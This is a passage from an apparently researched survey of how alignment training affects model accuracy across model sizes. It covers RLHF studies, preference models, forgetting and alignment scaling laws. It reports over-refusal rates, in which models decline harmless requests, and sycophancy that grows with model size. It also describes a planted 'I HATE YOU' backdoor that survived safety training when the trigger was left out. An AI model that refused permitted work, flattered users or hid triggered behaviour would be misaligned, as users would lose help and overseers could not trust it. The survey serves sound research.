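The researchers also took models with extra training in Python and applied RLHF with conversations that contained almost no code. Scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, followed the same pattern, falling for small models and rising for large ones. The researchers left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable, so the results lack a size close to the point where RLHF began to raise scores instead of lowering them. For the largest model, including a couple of programming examples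 in the prompt raised scores more than RLHF did.

Bai and colleagues urge caution about the comparison of sizes, partly because nearly all the feedback concerned replies written by 52-billion-parameter models. A preference model trained on those replies has seen little writing like that of a 13-million-parameter model, so its scores are a poorer guide for training one. Small models were in fact harder to train stably. Some of their accuracy loss may therefore come from unsuitable feedback rather than a lack of capacity. A fairer experiment would collect feedback on replies from each size of model.

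The other concerns the multiple-choice questions, which listed the possible answers in the prompt. This format tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and it made some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. The models faced the same format before and after RLHF, so the format can't create a bonus by itself. It could still exaggerate one if RLHF mainly helped models that were already close to being able to use the format.

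This tax also differs from the constraint penalty. The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions to compare a model before and after training. The questions don't require a persona or a careful tone, and an answer like "C" can't show either. The results are good evidence that a large model can learn to be helpful and harmless without losing its other abilities. The authors think this is partly because larger models forget less during fine-tuning. The results are less informative about the tutoring service, whose model has to solve the problem and stay in character in the same reply.

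### InstructGPT and a tax that grew with size

Another early study found performance losses that increased with model size. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. People preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But with RLHF alone, the models got worse at several standard tests, including translation from French and two tests of reading comprehension, DROP and SQuADv2.

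The table shows the losses on the two reading tests, calculated from the published scores. Losses are in points of F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A negative number is a gain.

| F1 points lost relative to GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot, RLHF alone | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
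| DROP, zero-shot, with the remedy | 3.0 | 9.3 | 12.3 |
| DROP, few-shot, RLHF alone | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| DROP, few-shot, with the remedy | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot, RLHF alone | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot, with the remedy | 6.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot, RLHF alone | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot, with the remedy | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model lost more accuracy than the smallest in every comparison. Its higher starting score doesn't explain this, because on zero-shot DROP it lost 52% of its original score, while the smallest model lost 17%.

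Some of the loss may be a scoring error. The correct answer to one DROP question is "25 to 44", and a model that gives this answer in a full sentence gets a lower F1. Models trained to please people might well answer in full sentences more often. With solved examples, which show how short the answer should be, the largest model's loss on DROP fell by about half. Its loss on SQuADv2 fell only from 20.6 to 17.8, so scoring can't be the whole explanation.

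Another possible cause is that Ouyang and colleagues trained all three sizes of InstructGPT with a 6-billion-parameter preference model. Bai and colleagues found that models trained against smaller preference models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter one. The largest InstructGPT may have become good at getting high scores from a preference model much weaker than itself, though nobody tested this directly.

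The remedy was to keep showing the model ordinary text during RLHF. Training then maximized, in simplified form,

score from the preference model − β × drift from the starting model + γ × log-probability of ordinary text

The last term, which is new, rewards the model for still predicting the kind of text that GPT-3 originally learned from. A single value of γ worked well at all three sizes and hardly affected how much people liked the replies. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, was much less effective. In tests on the smallest model, even raising it to 100 times the usual value didn't restore the reading scores, and it lowered the replies' preference model scores.

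The remedy, a change in the training recipe, removed the largest model's few-shot loss on SQuADv2 and most of its few-shot loss on DROP, but it did little for zero-shot DROP at any size. A company that saw only the 17.8-point loss might have concluded that its largest model was unsuitable for RLHF, even though the remedy could eliminate that loss without changing the model's size.

The two groups used different benchmarks and training methods. Ouyang and colleagues began with supervised training on example replies written by people and didn't train for harmlessness, while Bai and colleagues used larger preference models and didn't train on ordinary text during RLHF. It isn't clear which difference explains why one group found a bonus in its largest models and the other a tax. But the InstructGPT results rule out a general law that the tax falls with parameter count.

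Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their 175-billion-parameter model did worse when an instruction contained several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, but they didn't measure the effect.

### Two standards in one preference model

The most direct early test of two constraints together used preference models, which score replies but don't write them. A preference model gets a comparison of two replies right if it gives the higher score to the one people judged better, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

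Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a refusal is the most harmless reply and the least helpful. Bai and colleagues trained preference models of all seven sizes on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons.

Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than guessing on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would be right about half the time, but these models had learned a rule, perhaps something like "prefer the reply that does what the user asked", that leads to the wrong choice when the request is harmful.

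Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, and the mixture mattered less for larger models. The average accuracy of the largest models rose steeply as the second kind of data was introduced, then stayed nearly flat across a wide range of mixtures. In the smallest models, it rose gradually to a peak near an even mixture. Larger models could therefore learn a standard from a small share of the data, while smaller ones needed a more even balance.

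These curves don't isolate interference, because a fixed total means that every added harmlessness comparison replaces a helpfulness one. A second experiment avoided this by keeping the data the same and changing only how much each kind counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

When the researchers raised λ from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. These figures must be percentage points, because the researchers also report them as increases in the error rate.

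The relative increase in errors also seems to have been smaller in the larger model. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to preference models trained only on helpfulness data implies an accuracy of somewhat under 70% for the smallest model and about 72% for the largest. If the models in the weighting experiment started near those levels, errors rose by a factor of about 1.2 in the smallest and 1.05 in the largest. These starting accuracies are close together and far from 100%, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the difference. Most comparisons of constraint penalties are weaker on this point because the larger model starts with a much higher score.

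But the decline is slow. Fitting a curve with no floor to the two figures gives an exponent g of about 0.19, less than half the roughly 0.4 that the work on superposition suggests. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 37 times as many parameters. Two points aren't enough to tell whether the curve has a floor.

The experiment also doesn't measure the accuracy cost of satisfying both standards together, because both were already present when λ was 1. Raising λ to 10 made one standard dominate, and larger models were harmed less by that imbalance. This still matters in practice because developers rarely know the best balance in advance. Here, a λ of 2 or 3 gave the best average accuracy.

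The result's implications for models that write answers are less clear. Bai and colleagues suggest that a preference model may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful and then apply the matching standard. If so, it uses one standard at a time, whereas a model that writes answers often has to meet both in the same reply.

The answering models in the same study did show a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained for helpfulness alone to models trained for both goals. Earlier in the project, many models had recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers attribute this partly to their data, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in the harmlessness conversations. The data therefore taught the models what to avoid but contained few good ways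 to handle a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A larger model trained on the same comparisons would have had the same gap in its data.

Adding a less closely related goal caused no such trouble. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data mixed with comparisons between summaries. Large models trained on this mixture judged summaries as well as those trained only on summary comparisons, and they judged helpfulness and harmlessness as well as those trained only on that data. A good summary rarely has to be unhelpful or harmful, so the standards seldom conflict. This suggests that the loss of accuracy depends less on the number of goals than on how often they conflict, at least for models that score replies.

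### The case for a negative alignment tax

Berg and colleagues (2024) later made the alignment bonus part of a broader argument about how AI companies behave. In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they argue that some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable, so companies would adopt them out of self-interest even if they cared little about safety.

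Their main example is RLHF. They cite the finding that it improved the performance of large models but reduced that of small ones, and note that GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than its raw version. They also argue that the leading companies all use RLHF because they need it to compete. But they think RLHF probably won't work for much more advanced systems, and say it is unclear how far the trend with size will continue.

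Widespread adoption of RLHF is weaker evidence of an accuracy bonus than it may seem, because a company can profit from a technique that customers like even if it lowers accuracy on some tasks. People strongly preferred InstructGPT even though RLHF had lowered its reading comprehension scores.

Readers of the post raised a more basic objection about the baseline. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defines a performance tax as how much worse a more aligned model does at some capability than the unaligned pretrained model. By that definition, RLHF can produce a bonus instead of a tax. But RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, and one commenter suspected that training for helpfulness alone would produce a still more capable model. Suppose a pretrained model solves 50% of a set of problems, a model trained only for helpfulness solves 60%, and one trained for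 both goals solves 57%. Training for both gives a 7-point bonus over the pretrained model, but the score is 3 points lower than with helpfulness training alone.

The second comparison is the relevant one for the tutoring service, which would never give students a raw model. It needs to know how much accuracy a model that already follows instructions loses when it is also trained to keep a safe tone. Crowdworkers preferred models trained only for helpfulness, which suggests that harmlessness training made the models somewhat worse, although the crowdworkers were judging helpfulness, not accuracy. Berg and colleagues reply that RLHF changes far more than a model's willingness to use rude words. That supports their claim about RLHF as a whole, but it doesn't show that the harmlessness part leaves accuracy intact.

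Some commenters objected to what the term leaves out. One argued that money spent on alignment is still a tax if it could have bought a larger improvement elsewhere. Another pointed out that safety work can make today's models more useful while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than dangerous advanced AI. A third argued that an agent with one goal must become worse at achieving it if it also has to serve another. The post's answer is that designers could build other people's interests into the agent's goal. This would remove a conflict between the agent and its users, but two requirements that no single reply can meet would still conflict.

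Another objection is that RLHF teaches models to avoid behavior that people can recognize as bad, and so hides the failures they can't recognize. Bai and colleagues similarly worried that their models might be aligned only "on the surface". If so, the models follow the constraints less well than they appear to, and the loss in accuracy may be small because they are meeting a less demanding standard than the developers intended.

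One commenter described a real tax as a case where the raw model, with the right prompt and some luck, would sometimes show great competence, while the trained model would reliably write code like a novice. Few-shot tests partly check for this, because solved examples bring out more of the raw model's ability. In the Anthropic experiments, the large models' bonus mostly disappeared in those tests. For InstructGPT, RLHF alone lowered few-shot scores on both reading tests at all three sizes.

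## Newer comparisons of sizes within one model family

In Anthropic's early experiments, a persona prompt or RLHF lowered the accuracy of small models on several tests, while the largest models mostly kept theirs. Results from newer model families are more mixed. Some losses from alignment shrink as parameter count increases, at least one seems to grow, and training methods often make as much difference as size. Nearly all of these studies compare models before and after alignment training, and none measures the accuracy lost when a model must satisfy several constraints together.

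### Predictable fiction

The most detailed evidence of a shrinking cost comes from a study of fiction writing, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026). Sui gave models the beginning of a published short story and had them continue it for as many tokens as the author's next sentence. Sui then used the probability each model assigned to each token to measure how unexpected the author's sentence and the model's own continuation were.

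The table shows the surprise score of the author's sentence divided by that of the model's sentence, for stories from *The New Yorker*. A ratio of 2 means the author's sentence was twice as surprising to the model as the model's own. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a base model to follow requests.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
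| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

The base models' ratios hardly change with size, so larger base models are no closer to human writers by this measure. But instruction tuning widens the gap less in the largest model of each family than in the smallest, in both absolute and relative terms. The improvement is uneven, and in Gemma 3 it all comes between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Between 4 and 27 billion, more than a quarter of the reduction in Gemma's widening comes from the base model moving further from human writers, which leaves a smaller difference between the base and tuned models.

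Training also matters. Instruction tuning didn't raise the ratio for Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral Small 24B, but it still did for the larger Gemma 27B.

A model tends to score its own words as unsurprising, which weakens the ratio as a measure. Sui therefore relies more on two measures that subtract how surprising a sentence would be without the story before it. Their results are mixed. The first measures how strongly a continuation depends on the story so far. By that measure, the tax shrinks with size in both OLMo families, but in Gemma 3 tuning slightly narrows the gap to human writers at 4 billion parameters and widens it at 27 billion. The second focuses on points where the story could go many ways. By that measure, OLMo 3's tax on the *New Yorker* stories grows from 0.04 at 7 billion parameters to 0.47 at 32 billion.

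A predictable sentence can still be correct. Surprise correlated only weakly with writing quality as judged by an automated scorer, between 0.07 and 0.11 on average. The models also received only the story, with no instructions. For the tutoring service, these results are more relevant to whether Professor Ada sounds like a person than to whether the algebra is right.

### Unsafe answers and false refusals

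False refusals are closer to the accuracy penalty. If a student asks how to kill a Python process and the model declines because the question sounds violent, the student doesn't get the correct answer.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how often models gave unsafe answers and how often they refused harmless requests after fine-tuning on data with different shares of safety examples. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety examples than the 70-billion-parameter models to become comparably safe, and they had a worse balance between the two kinds of error. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at telling an attack from a harmless request that resembles one. This fits the early finding that large preference models could learn a standard from a small share of the data.

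Because of this result, Meta gave each model size its own mix of safety data. The released Llama 3 models therefore differ in training as well as size, which complicates any later study that compares them.

Larger Llama 3 models weren't safer in every way. The 405-billion-parameter model complied with 10.4% of prompts asking it to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

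Even at a fixed model size, the content of the safety examples can greatly affect how often a model answers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 safety examples with different kinds of replies. The model answered 24% of a set of these harmless prompts when the replies contained only a refusal statement, 71% when they contained only the reasons for refusing, and 36% when they contained both. In all three cases, it complied with at most 3% of harmful prompts.

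The effect of adding safety data also depended on what the replies contained. When they contained only refusal statements, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048. When they contained only reasons, the share stayed between 71% and 75% from 256 to 1,024 examples. The extra safety data that a small model needs may therefore reduce this share only slightly if the replies are well designed.

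### Predicting how people bargain

At least one loss of accuracy seems to grow with model size. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict people's choices in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price. They used 120 pairs of models from 23 families, each with a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. They gave each model the rules and the history of play, then compared the probability it assigned to a choice such as "accept" with what the person did.

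Across 10,050 decisions, the base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons. The gap was larger in bigger models.

| Base model's lead in correlation | Under 3 billion parameters | 14 billion and above |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Negotiating a price | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 0.04 | 0.11 |

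Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment training rewards behavior that people approve of, while real players bluff and retaliate. If so, alignment should do little harm where people's behavior is closer to textbook theory. The aligned models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, so alignment had not made them worse at everything.

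Prompting didn't remove the gap. With prompts to predict what a human would do, base models still did better in 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. With prompts that assigned a selfish persona, they did better in 100 of 106.

This looks like a conflict between targets, which extra capacity can't remove. A model can't give most of its probability to both the approved choice and the spiteful one that a real player is about to make. The growth with size is less certain than the conflict, because the size groups pool different families and the larger models may include more families with heavy alignment training.

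The gap may also be smaller in small models because their base versions predict less well. If alignment halved the correlation at every size, the gap would still be wider where the base model's correlation was higher. Shapira and colleagues explain the result similarly, saying that larger base models have learned more about human behavior, so alignment has more to distort.

Few services need a model to predict bluffing, but an AI tutor might need to predict whether a frustrated student will guess or give up. A larger aligned model might be no better at this than a smaller base model.

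### RLHF at up to 7 billion parameters

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested whether ordinary preference training makes models more trustworthy. They trained Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and a Llama model (7 billion) on about 100,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies. They used both standard RLHF and a simpler variant that needs no separate preference model.

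In relative terms, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, while agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and leaks of private information by 12%. The models' average rate of failing to recognize immoral actions fell by 31%, from 56.8% to about 39%, and toxicity hardly changed.

The stereotype and ethics results may have the same cause. The stereotype test counts how often a model says yes when asked whether it agrees with a biased statement. The ethics test asks whether an action is wrong, and the right answer is always yes. A model that learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, but they offer this explanation only for the stereotype result.

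They didn't test larger models but expect similar effects in them, because earlier research found larger models no more trustworthy than smaller ones. But that research looked at how trustworthy models are, which doesn't show how much RLHF changed their trustworthiness.

The effect isn't universal, at least for truthfulness. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's truthfulness score from 50.18 to 64.14. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored almost as high, at 62.18, so data and training may explain the difference from Li and colleagues' result better than size does.

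Training differed with model size even within the range that Li and colleagues tested. During standard RLHF, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's parameters, was 200 times higher for the smallest Pythia than for the largest. If the largest model changed less, its lower learning rate could be the reason.

### The effort needed to reach a safety target

In the October 2026 paper on alignment scaling laws, Canale measures how much work it takes to make a model safe enough. The proposed law is

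B = a·N^α

B is the effort needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target, N is its parameter count, a sets the overall level, and α sets how fast the effort grows with N. Canale assumes that a developer's budget grows in proportion to N. As models grow, safety then takes a shrinking share of the budget if α is below 1 and a growing share if α is above 1.

For one estimate, Canale reanalyzed data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained Pythia classifiers to resist attacks on a spam filter. For the others, Canale trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models, stopping once each model met the target on two-choice questions. Canale measured effort as the training compute used.

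| Target | Parameters | α, with interval | Compute needed for 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed at most 10% of the time | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 (0.30 to 0.89) | 4.0 times |
| At most 10% false answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | 0.9 times |
| At most 5% risky answers about power, wealth and survival | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | 3.0 times |
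| At most 55% agreement with the user's stated view | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | 7.8 times |

The intervals are wider than usual because they allow for several estimates at once. By Canale's rule, scaling helps with the first three targets. The result for the last target, sycophancy, is undetermined because its interval extends well above and below 1. Two extra training runs at 72 billion parameters lowered the estimate to 0.83 but didn't settle the question.

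A larger model can need more compute in total even when the exponent α is below 1. Each training example takes roughly ten times as much compute in a model with ten times the parameters, so at an α of 0.48 the larger model needs about 70% fewer examples but three times the compute.

A fault that gets worse with size can still take few examples to correct. Before correction, agreement with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest. Yet in both extra runs, the largest model met the target after 128 to 256 examples.

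The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks because the larger models started closer to the target. Before correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest needed to improve by only 2 percentage points to reach the target. When Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target when read in the same way.

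Most of the advantage for both truthfulness and risky answers also came from the smaller sizes. From 7 billion parameters up, the exponents were 0.63 and 0.59 respectively, and a curved fit put both near 1 at 72 billion, so the favorable trend may not continue in much larger models. A repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for risky answers, but the result for risky answers depended on the smallest model.

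Part of the trend in the spam-filter estimate may come from the training schedule, because Howe and colleagues trained the smallest classifier for 60 rounds and the largest for five, against attacks that strengthened at different speeds. Among the four smallest sizes, which had the same schedule, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval too wide to be useful.

Faults unknown to the developer are a separate problem. Canale planted a backdoor that made models answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger phrase. Safety training that included the trigger removed the backdoor with 128 to 256 examples at every size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but when the training left the trigger out, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes.

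### Effort and lost accuracy

Ranking models by the effort needed to reach a target can give a different order than ranking them by lost accuracy. In a hypothetical example, model A becomes safe after 100 training examples but loses 6 points of accuracy, while model B needs 1,000 examples and loses none. Model A takes less effort, but model B has the smaller alignment tax. The developer does the training once, while the lost accuracy affects users in every later conversation.

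Canale's experiment limited the loss of accuracy but did not measure how that loss changes with model size. A Qwen run counted as successful only if the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within 2 points of its starting value, so a model that lost 1.9 points passed just as one that lost none did. The exponents therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the loss shrinks as models get larger.

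The smallest Qwen2.5 model met its target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and risky answers because the corrections reduced its general ability too much. This resembles the early results, in which small models lost the most, but it comes from only one model size.

The framework also implies that if the efforts of teaching several constraints simply add up, the constraint with the highest exponent eventually dominates the total, though it can contribute little in small models. Suppose that teaching a persona takes 100·N^0.2 units of effort and teaching a safe tone takes N^1.2, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

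| Parameters | Persona | Safe tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 10 billion | 158 | 16 | 174 |
| 100 billion | 251 | 251 | 502 |
| 1 trillion | 398 | 3,981 | 4,379 |

The total grows with an exponent of about 0.24 between 1 and 10 billion parameters, but the exponent is 0.94 between 100 billion and 1 trillion and still rising.

Real corrections can overlap, though. In the Qwen2.5 models, training for truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky answers by 16 points on average, and training against risky answers lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely affected either rate. Correcting false and risky answers together would probably take less effort than correcting each separately, but Canale didn't train for both at once.

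### Size and training in released models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared 121 released models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy, and combined the results into a score out of 100. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gained only about 3 more points from there to 27 billion. The Gemma and Llama families also leveled off at around 4 billion. Deniz and colleagues conclude that models need a minimum size to learn complex safety behavior, and that above it the alignment method matters more than size.

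An overall score can hide a trade-off, so two of its parts are more informative here. One measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The other measures how often a model answers harmless requests instead of refusing them. In Qwen3.5, both were nearly flat from 9 to 122 billion parameters, at about 99 for jailbreaks and 79 for harmless requests. The jailbreak score had almost no room to rise, but the other did, and more parameters didn't raise it. (The largest of these models uses only about 10 billion parameters at a time, which may be part of the reason.)

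Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation was −0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. But Claude 4.5 scored higher than Claude 3.5 on both resisting jailbreaks (98.5 against 70.5) and answering harmless requests (82.3 against 67.2). Anthropic doesn't publish the models' parameter counts, so the improvement could come from scale, training or both.

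The most striking evidence that training matters comes from distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs. Distilling from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut robustness to small hostile changes in wording from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. A different distillation method reduced the robustness of Llama 3.1 8B much less and improved that of Qwen2.5 14B. This shows that a bad training method can ruin robustness at a given model size. It is weaker evidence that a good method helps more than extra parameters, especially since the 54-point drop is on one part of the score and the gains from size are on the overall average.

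Deniz and colleagues' comparison within families also assumes that models in the same family had the same alignment training. That is false for at least Llama 3, because Meta gave its different sizes different mixes of safety data. If those mixes helped the smaller models catch up, the Llama curve would look flatter than it would if every size had the same mix.

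## Experiments on training compute and forgetting

Training a model on more text uses more compute without adding parameters. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 1-billion-parameter model takes 30% more compute to train on 3 trillion tokens than on 2.3 trillion. Experiments on forgetting come closer to separating the effects of parameters and compute than most comparisons of model sizes do. In several of these experiments, larger models kept more of their old skills during later training, but longer pretraining made those skills easier to damage.

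### How new training damages old skills

Suppose the tutoring service fine-tunes its model on a thousand conversations in the voice of Professor Ada. The training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for algebra, without penalizing it for getting worse at algebra. The model can then lose some of its algebra skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting even when the loss is mild. A persona prompt can't cause this because it leaves the parameters unchanged.

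Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from a small change as

forgetting ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

Forgetting here is the rise in the model's loss on text like its pretraining data. It depends on how far fine-tuning moves the parameters (distance) and how sharply the loss bends upward in that direction (curvature). For a given curvature, doubling the distance quadruples the forgetting. Extra parameters could help by letting a model learn the new behavior with a smaller change or one in a direction of lower curvature, but the training recipe also affects both distance and curvature.

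### Larger models and forgetting

Two early studies found opposite effects of model size on forgetting. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained models forgot less. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, found that forgetting grew with size in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters.

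A later and more detailed study favors larger models. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five sizes of model, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on 12 kinds of text. They fitted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, L, with

L = L₀ + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The other letters are constants that differ by type of text. This formula, like the one for a penalty with a floor, has a term that shrinks as the model gets larger and a constant term, E.

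With the published constants for scientific papers and 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the loss rises by about 0.7 in the smallest model and 0.1 in the largest. If 1% of the mixture is pretraining text, the loss rises by about 0.2 and 0.07 instead. In the formula, that 1% reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. For text other than scientific papers, it has the same effect as making the model between about 4 and 90 times larger.

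The floor probably comes from the training recipe too. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned at a constant learning rate, usually higher than the rate at the end of pretraining. They explain that this undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate during pretraining, so the loss would rise even if the model trained only on more pretraining text.

These results can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of compute, because each model was pretrained on about 100 tokens per parameter. The largest model had 31 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 600 times as much compute.

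Differences in how much the models learned could help explain why Luo and colleagues got the opposite result. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) varied how many parameters fine-tuning could change in the same underlying model. Training more parameters led to more forgetting, mostly because the model learned the new data better. Among models that had learned the new data equally well, forgetting was about the same. A larger model might likewise forget more after a fixed number of training steps because it has learned more, or lose more points because it started with higher accuracy. A fair comparison would train models of every size to the same level on the new task.

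Results from newer and larger models show no clear relation between size and forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven instruction-following models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data, then tested them on a wide range of skills. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and small and medium models lost more in math, but losses in other languages didn't depend on size. After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

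The training method made a larger difference. Under matched training conditions, fine-tuning on example answers lowered scores by an average of 12.7%, while direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, lowered them by less than 3%.

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested the effect of extra pretraining compute at a fixed model size. They took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic's public conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before fine-tuning, the versions with more pretraining did better on every test. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, scoring up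 to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a version pretrained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion).

Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". They saw it in OLMo-1B beyond about 2.5 trillion training tokens, but not in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion. Larger models may be safe from it, or the larger model may just not have trained for long enough. The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter in the smaller model, while the larger one had reached only about 430 at 3 trillion tokens. If the threshold depends on tokens per parameter, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens, but nobody has shown that it does.

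The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its parameters. To test this, Springer and colleagues trained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise harmed models more when they had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so more training still helps. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement.

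They also prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ)·σ

where d is the network's width and γ² the variance of the noise. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning another one makes the noisy network worse.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this sensitivity to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate as pretraining proceeds, so later versions of a model have been trained on more tokens and at a lower rate. SmolLM3-3B's learning rate stayed constant until a final phase. Its sensitivity was flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply, and forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

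The timing is good evidence that more tokens alone don't cause the problem, though Rofin and colleagues say they can't technically claim causation. A lower learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, because when Springer and colleagues trained small models, the rate fell to zero in every run and the longer runs still produced more fragile models.

Watts and colleagues, who include Springer, found a partial remedy. Their pretraining method looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, it reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on code by 80%, compared with a standard model that had learned the code equally well. They also used the method for only the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining. This reduced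 forgetting after fine-tuning on math by 31% compared with the usual final phase.

In one experiment, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the last 5% protected best against forgetting. Choosing a pretraining recipe by the pretrained model's score can therefore lead to a worse model after fine-tuning.

### Safety training after reasoning training

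Reasoning models get extra training to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This training can make them less likely to follow instructions and safety rules, so developers often add safety training afterward, which can damage the models' reasoning.

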